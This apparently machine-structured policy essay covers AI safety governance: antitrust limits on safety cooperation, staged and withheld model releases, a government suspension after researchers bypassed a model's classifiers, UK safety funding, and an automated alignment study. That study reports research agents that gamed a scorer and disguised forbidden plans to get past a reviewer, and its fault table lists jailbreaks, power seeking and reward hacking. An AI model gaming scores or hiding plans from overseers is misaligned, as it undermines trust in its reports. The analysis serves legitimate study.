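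The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they were seeking protection from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk to them.

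Stanley Woodward, who heads the Department of Justice's competition division, was more encouraging. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. That statement would be a good model for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle whether rivals can discuss how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

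The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, noted in *The Prompt* (2026) that the agencies were also rewriting the withdrawn guidelines in July. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the chamber asked competition experts in November about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One objected even to weighing safety against competition, arguing that officials lack the expertise and might then have to consider any other social goal.

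On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in California. They claim that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Part of their evidence is that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The subscribers accept that each company is free to slow down on its own.

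Endorsing an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, since an endorsement does not specify who will delay what or for how long. American courts also require more than similar behaviour by rivals to prove an agreement. Even so, the suit supports Felstead's point that fear of litigation can discourage cooperation, because companies have to pay lawyers even when they win.

### Could safety cooperation become a cartel?

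Developers that cooperate on safety also compete on what their models can do. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's essay, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model can be released. The leading companies might choose an expensive test that they have already passed but a newcomer cannot afford. The French developer Mistral accused established companies of seeking regulation that favours them. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

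Companies can abuse cooperation on safety. In 1969 the American government accused the country's main carmakers of using their joint work on pollution controls to delay fitting them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Their cooperation may have prolonged the pollution it was supposed to reduce, because no company had to fear that a rival would solve the problem first. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak safety standard and stop trying to exceed it.

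If only the leading companies pause, smaller developers can catch up, so such a pause is a poor way to protect a monopoly. But if the law makes everyone pause, the leaders keep their position while newcomers wait. A government could reduce this advantage by applying the pause only to models above a dangerous level of capability, letting smaller developers continue below it. It could also have people who don't work for the leading companies choose the tests.

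Cooperation can also spread dangerous knowledge. A test that brings out a model's full hacking ability may show a rival how to train for that ability. In coordinated pausing, other developers learn from the warning alone that the capability is achievable, and a dishonest developer could use the pause to copy it. Alaga and Schuett's proposed ban on publishing related research would limit what outsiders learn, but participating developers would still receive the warning.

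The 2025 exercise avoided much of this problem because neither company gave the other its model weights. But withholding the weights also made the testing less thorough. Anthropic, for example, could not use any test that relied on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

An independent tester could examine both companies' unreleased models and tell each company only what it needs to fix. This would keep methods and release plans from rivals, which would also reduce the legal risk. The tester would need the kind of access that METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI for six days, and would need it before an accident.

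## Deciding what to release: GPT-2, open weights and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that finds a danger in its own model still has to decide who may use it. OpenAI made such a decision publicly in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse, so at first it released only a small version.

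### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 came in four sizes, and the larger ones wrote more reliably. OpenAI released the weights of the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In May it also published samples of all four models' output so that others could build programs to detect such text.

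*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. OpenAI gave four research groups early access under a legal agreement, and they studied whether GPT-2's text could mislead people, whether extremists could use the model, how to detect its text and what biases it had. OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no clear cases of them doing so, and the discussion had declined by May. Most of these people had little technical skill, and OpenAI believed press coverage of its own announcement had attracted them. It could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

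Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. They also complained that academics could not check claims about the model without access to it. The delay was also easy to get around. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not protect a model OpenAI had already described, because a motivated group could reproduce it.

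A staged release also depends on good security. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates the near-term effects of openness from its effects on a race to build very advanced AI. Bostrom expects the near-term effects to be mostly good. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use them. A single company becoming more open would probably speed up research, but a rule forcing every company to be open might slow it down, because companies would earn less from their discoveries and might invest less in making them.

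In the long run, openness could make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer a year ahead could do that work and still be first, but one a month ahead would lose its lead by doing so. A close race would also discourage any safety method that makes an AI slower or less capable. This matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading developer is less cautious when its lead is smaller.

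A closer race makes it harder for one small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Some people also hope that many rival AIs would keep each other in check, but Bostrom doubts it, partly because systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw.

He favours openness about safety methods and goals, which helps outsiders supervise a developer without helping its rivals much. When he wrote, the leading companies still published much of their research. They have since become far more secretive about their methods, and the dispute is now mostly about whether to release model weights.

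### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that outsiders need them for research. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, says restrictions would slow AI safety research, including research into how models work internally. Anyone who downloads an open model can alter its parts to see what changes, and can read all of its reasoning, which Anthropic could not do when it tested OpenAI's models.

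Supporters also fear a concentration of power. CSET quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that a few proprietary systems controlling what people read would be more dangerous than any catastrophe from misused open models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that governments and companies spend heavily on restricting access but neglect the defences that would make an attack less harmful.

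The third argument comes from open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and report flaws. Inspection works less well for AI, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Outsiders can still test an open model as much as they like, and a hospital or bank can run it without sending private data to another company.

The main arguments against open weights are that nobody can recall them after release and that users can remove the safeguards. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to comply with dangerous requests that the developer trained it to refuse. The developer's filters and monitoring also no longer apply when the model runs on the user's own computer.

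In 2025, researchers made some progress on this problem. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models that August, OpenAI trained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Retraining is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

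Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse either. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. But Anthropic noticed the attacks and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running an open model on their own machines.

### How much time a withheld release buys

Withholding a dangerous model helps only until someone else releases one that can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a gap of five to 22 months, depending on the test. Both estimates concern general ability, so the gap in a particular skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter. A withheld model may also be harder to match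 than a released one, because rivals cannot train models on its answers.

Three months is very little time to repair software. By convention, researchers who find a security flaw keep it secret for 90 days so that the software's makers can fix it. If someone reported a flaw on the day a developer announced a withheld model, and an open model followed after the average interval of three months, the open model would arrive just as the 90 days ended. Defenders would have no extra time to find the flaw, confirm it or persuade users to install the repair.

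The leader can still help after others catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that by then it will probably have a better model and the computing power to run more copies, and it can use both for defence. This is more promising for software, where a better model can find and repair flaws first, than for biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a weaker one.

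### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer.

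Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar models, so it gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

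Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a 244-page report on it, the first such report it had published without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. This closely resembles the kind of openness Bostrom prefers, although outsiders had to trust most of the figures.

There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it completed one simulated attack on a computer network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten, according to results quoted in thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The institute's tests measured whole attacks, so they do not settle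 that narrower question, but they suggest that the public already had a good part of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

### What defenders did with the time

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

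Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was harder to repair. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, with these results for flaws that it or others rated high or critical:

| Stage by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
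| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records after nearly five months. Of 26,153 findings of all severities, Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% to maintainers. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's data. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it.

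Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers. The slow repairs are a bigger problem. Mythos Preview made flaws easy to find, but people still had to check and fix them, and Anthropic offered free use of the model worth 25 times its donations. It would probably have made better use of the delay by giving maintainers more money.

### The public version, and a comparison with Astra

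In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released such a model to customers as Claude Fable 5. A few trusted Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 and blocked those that looked like hacking, along with many that were probably harmless. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. It also says the American and British governments, among others, helped test them for thousands of hours without finding a general way round them.

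The sequence fits the prediction that developers will use better safeguards to release more powerful models sooner. Anthropic had said in April that this was its aim. But the public could not tell whether the safeguards had improved that much in 18 days or whether Anthropic had accepted more risk.

OpenAI split access to Astra in a similar way in September. It plans to widen access for defenders through Daybreak, a programme that thezvi describes as OpenAI's version of Glasswing.

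| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public access | Small version at once, full model after nine months | Blocked version nine weeks after the announcement | Blocked version 27 days after OpenAI's warning |
| Who got more access | Four research groups | About 50 organisations, then fewer for Mythos 5 | A small group of testers |
| Main protection | Delay | Delay, then classifiers | Classifiers |
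| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's method gave defenders nine weeks before the public had the model. OpenAI's method gave the public the model's other benefits sooner, but it relied on the blocks from the first day. Anthropic was also relying on the blocks by June.

### The American government's part

The Trump administration began to influence who could use Mythos soon after its announcement. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Glasswing, according to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026). Officials apparently cited a shortage of computing power, which the head of Glasswing denied.

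President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. It would have invited developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Sharing would have been voluntary, with no penalties or licences. Trump cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned to object. Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

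He signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison, found it substantially the same as the earlier version, except that it cut the 90 days to 30. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count, and the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

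Ten days later, on 12 June, the same government's Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 as well, although the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could also demonstrate the exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

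The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

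The legal basis for the suspension was doubtful. The government relied on export controls, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that a competitor's private report to a cabinet member led to a worldwide shutdown without any published independent check. He proposes a review agency with a wider choice of responses:

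| What the agency confirms | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to someone misusing the model | Narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

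According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding belonged in the first row. Rasser's agency would have had 72 hours to check an urgent claim, which seems feasible if it had tested the model before release. The agency would need far more staff than the government's existing AI testing centre, which has roughly 30.

### When restriction pushes users elsewhere

Demand for an AI model remains after access to it is restricted. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models people as choosing between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, according to their relative costs. A policy that changes those costs can move people to governed channels, have little effect, or backfire by driving them to ungoverned ones.

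An example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose a security engineer values AI help at 10. The drawbacks of a closed model include its price, identity checks and wrongly refused requests, while those of an open model include the trouble of running it and its weaker performance.

| Cost of closed model | Cost of open model | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | Uses the closed model |
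| 8 | 7 | Switches to the open model, where nobody is monitoring |
| 8 | 12 | Uses the closed model, because no open one is worth the trouble |
| 11 | 12 | Does without |

Attackers face the same choice. A strict limit on a closed model can stop them as long as open models are much worse, though it may stop defenders too. But the cost of the open model then falls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) finds that as a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people have a reason to acquire it. The engineer in the third row moves to the second row when the open model's cost drops from 12 to 7, even though the restriction has not changed.

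A restriction is therefore most useful for abilities that no open model yet has, and regulators should review it as open models improve. If Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7, the June suspension was not very useful by this standard, because anyone who wanted only that ability could still get it from an open model, while customers who relied on Fable 5 for ordinary work lost access to Fable 5. Rasser also warns that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models.

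Making the monitored channel easier for legitimate users to use reduces the problem. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded a programme that blocks verified security professionals less often. It has three levels of access, and Glasswing members move to one of them. But somebody has to decide who qualifies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board could choose who gets early access in a staged release, so that testers would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own programmes, and the White House blocked one expansion. An independent researcher they turned down had no neutral body to ask.

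## Public money for safety research: the UK programmes

Differential technology development means delaying dangerous abilities, for example by withholding a model, and developing protective techniques sooner. Governments can fund the protective work, and Britain has two programmes that do so. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research, runs Safeguarded AI, which funds mathematical tools for proving that software and machinery will behave safely.

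### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined and the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund also offers researchers computing power. It had £5 million of Amazon cloud credits for this at launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

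Applicants first sent in an outline. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for judging outlines: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, and a separate panel then assessed the revised proposals. More than 800 applied, 101 reached the shortlist and 60 won grants, a success rate of under 8%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

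OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. It said its money would not "influence the existing process" of selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. However, AISI's rules for the first round let each funder score applications by its own criteria. The field is also small enough for funders, advisers and grantees to overlap. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a member of the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won a grant.

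It is too early to judge the research. AISI advised applicants to plan for projects of four to six months if it was funding them directly, and six to 24 months otherwise (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). It has announced figures for applications and grants, but not for findings. In late November 2026, AISI told the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It would be unreasonable to expect 60 grants to change that within a year.

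In February, AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer. In a later notice, *The Alignment Project*, AISI said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two members of the alignment team that ran the fund have left government and helped to found Resolution, a non-profit that will do alignment research itself. Resolution has a grant of $160 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, though $52 million of it depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the philanthropic funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. AISI announced its grants about five months after its application deadline, but it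 had hundreds of applicants to compare.

Resolution admits that the field is short of experienced researchers and that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse. More public money will therefore not automatically produce more research. Some of it might be better spent on training researchers, or on paying AISI's own staff enough to stay.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

ARIA's £59 million programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It relies on formal verification. Engineers write a mathematical model of a system, such as a firewall, and a specification, such as that no unauthorised message gets through. One program searches for a proof that the model meets the specification in every possible case, and a second program, small and trusted, checks each step of the proof. Checking a proof is easy, though finding one can be extremely hard, so an untrustworthy AI can do the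 searching and the checker will reject any false proof.

An American military research programme showed about a decade ago that this can work. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the proofs took a great deal of human labour, and ARIA hopes AI can now do that work. A proof covers only what the model and the specification include. If the firewall's specification assumes that nobody steals an administrator's password, the proof does not cover attacks that use a stolen one.

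ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act in the world only when it could prove the action safe. ARIA hoped that if the gatekeeper worked in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only in this way. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, and it funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare bids.

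In November 2025, shortly before the bids were due, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the competition. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent models had all exceeded his expectations. He thought that commercial developers would soon produce most of the abilities he wanted without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every bid. ARIA moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to the verification tools.

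ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, which events had disproved. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved from what the 2022 paper on differential technology development calls a safety technology, which modifies the dangerous system, to a defensive one, which protects people from it.

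ARIA was right to stop paying for something the industry was about to build anyway. The episode also shows how hard it is to choose technologies years ahead when the field moves faster than a grant programme. The new plan also rests on a guess, that AI will be good enough at proofs by 2027 to verify real-world systems. So far, one team has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. The harder test will come when ARIA's new cybersecurity teams try to build verified components and others try to break them.

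### How the sums compare

OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to the technology publication *The Information*. Dividing this by 181 days gives $37 million a day. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, so the programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | Total in dollars | Equivalent in OpenAI's 2025 research spending |
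|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (£27 million) | $36 million | 1 day |
| Safeguarded AI (£59 million) | $79 million | 2 days |
| Resolution's grant | $160 million | 4 days |

OpenAI is only one developer, and its spending has probably grown since. Its total includes safety research, but companies rarely publish how much they spend on safety, so outsiders can't directly compare public and private spending on it. A modest grant can pay for a mathematician for several years, but not for repeated experiments on the largest models.

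Some other public programmes buy results instead of funding research proposals. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ended a two-year contest in August 2025 with $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. Prizes suit goals that judges can measure. In 2025 the EU's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help testing general-purpose models, which supports enforcement more than it advances the science.

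### Research that makes AI safer but not stronger

A public funder that wants protective technology to arrive first has to avoid paying for the dangerous kind by accident. This is difficult because the same research often does both. Several projects that the British programmes support could make AI more capable as well as safer:

| Research | How it could improve safety | How it could improve capability |
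|---|---|---|
| LawZero's "Scientist AI" | People can inspect its reasoning | It judges the reliability of information better |
| A more predictable training method, from Stanford | Developers can steer a model away from bad behaviour | It may train models faster and improve their performance |
| ARIA's verification tools | Software comes with a proof that it meets its specification | Developers can use the tools to train models to reason |

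Dalrymple considers the last of these a benefit, because models that are better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful. He may be right, but better formal reasoning would probably help with other tasks too. AISI's five criteria don't include whether a project would speed up AI in general.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined the same problem in the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety. It combined each model's scores on tests of general ability into a single capability score, and checked across dozens of models how closely this score predicted results on each safety benchmark. Results on many safety benchmarks were correlated with both general ability and the computing power used in training. Scores for moral knowledge and truthfulness followed general ability closely, while scores for social bias and for harmful behaviour in text-based games did not. More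 capable models did worse on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

A company could therefore train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise and present this as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* recommends that researchers count work as safety research only if they can empirically separate its goals from general capability. This suggests that funders should spend less on problems that ordinary progress is already solving and more on those that it does not affect or makes worse.

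A weak correlation with capability does not prove that a test is useful, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability. A strong correlation is also no reason to ignore a problem, since a doctor using an AI system needs true answers regardless of how the system came to give them. A better way to check a particular technique is to apply it to one model and compare the model's safety and general ability before and after.

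Some safety techniques may be adopted only if they also make models more capable. The best example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began as alignment research and which Irving helped to establish. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that was not. Companies adopted the method because it improved their products. A funder that refused to support anything that made models more useful would have rejected it. But the method also helped to make chatbots a commercial success, which brought more money and competitors into the AI race.

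It seems more sensible to ask how much a project would add to safety compared with capability, and whether a company would pay for it anyway. Companies usually fund work that improves their products, so public money goes further on work they neglect, such as independent tests or theory that may take years to become useful.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought go further and argue for speeding up AI applications that would help people manage dangerous technology. These include tools for forecasting, for negotiating and checking agreements, and for automating safety research. If AI progress is fast, having such a tool even a few months earlier could matter a great deal. Funders could help by collecting specialised data, paying for computing power, or preparing organisations to use the tools as soon as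 they work.

This argument depends on speeding up the helpful application without speeding up everything else. ARIA's cancelled competition is a warning, because general-purpose models overtook the specialised work before it began. DARPA's contest is more encouraging, since it directed existing AI towards repairing software. The tools can also be misused, as a program that helps governments reach an agreement could help a cartel do the same. Funders would probably do best to concentrate on what the market supplies slowly, such as data for a specialised use and training for its users.

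### Making developers pay a share

Because public funds are so small beside developers' budgets, some researchers would rather change how developers spend their own money. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's research budget for the first half of 2025 would have been $2.2 billion, about 60 times the Alignment Project's funding. A legislature could make this spending compulsory.

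OpenAI made a smaller promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024 it dissolved the team, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share would have fallen to a twentieth once the company's total computing power had quadrupled, because the pledge was based on the original amount.

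A legal requirement would need a definition of safety spending, and companies would have good reason to stretch it. A developer that spends $9 billion on research, $1 billion of it on safety, could relabel $1.5 billion of work on making its products more reliable as safety and move $1.5 billion of training costs into a budget for product infrastructure. It would then report $2.5 billion of safety spending out of $7.5 billion, or exactly one-third, without having done any more safety research.

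Companies have relabelled other spending as research under other laws. China once cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) estimates that about a quarter of the research spending those firms reported was really for something else. The boundary between safety research and work on more powerful AI would be at least as hard to police, because the same experiment can serve both purposes.

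A regulator could count computing power instead of money, because data centres keep records of which jobs they run, but it would still have to decide which jobs were safety research. A narrow list of qualifying work, such as outside testing, security for model weights and research the company publishes, would be easier to audit. However, it would miss some useful work and soon go out of date.

A levy would avoid most of these problems. If developers had paid 1% of their research spending to an independent fund, OpenAI would have contributed $67 million for half of 2025, nearly twice the Alignment Project's total funding. Companies could still try to understate their research spending, but nobody would have to decide which experiments counted as safety. The fund could also support ideas that do not fit a company's plans; OpenAI has given this as a reason for paying for outside research. The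 fund's weakness is that outside researchers often lack access to the most advanced models.

### What automated researchers change

In August 2026 a study by Anthropic raised a different question for funders, which is how much of this research people still need to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that invented and tested ways to correct faults in small open-weight models. They chose ten faults for which benchmarks already existed:

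| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
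| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a model that went from 40% to 70% scored one-half. The program then took the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another.

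The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced general ability, and kept one benchmark secret to check whether the improvement was real. The leading method beat the original model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

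For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

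An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips, and a person cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

The researchers found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. Some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

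In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve a partly trained version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of conversations that produced the final score, which makes the result less impressive. It still suggests that a developer may be able to use one model to correct much of the next model's bad behaviour, as long as somebody has already identified and measured that behaviour.

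Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many vague tasks that people find hard to check, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer would then be confident in an unsafe model, even though no AI had tried to sabotage the work. Irving co-wrote the paper, yet Resolution plans to invest heavily in automation. It hopes to catch errors by testing each idea against both mathematical theory and experiments, and admits that this may not work in time.

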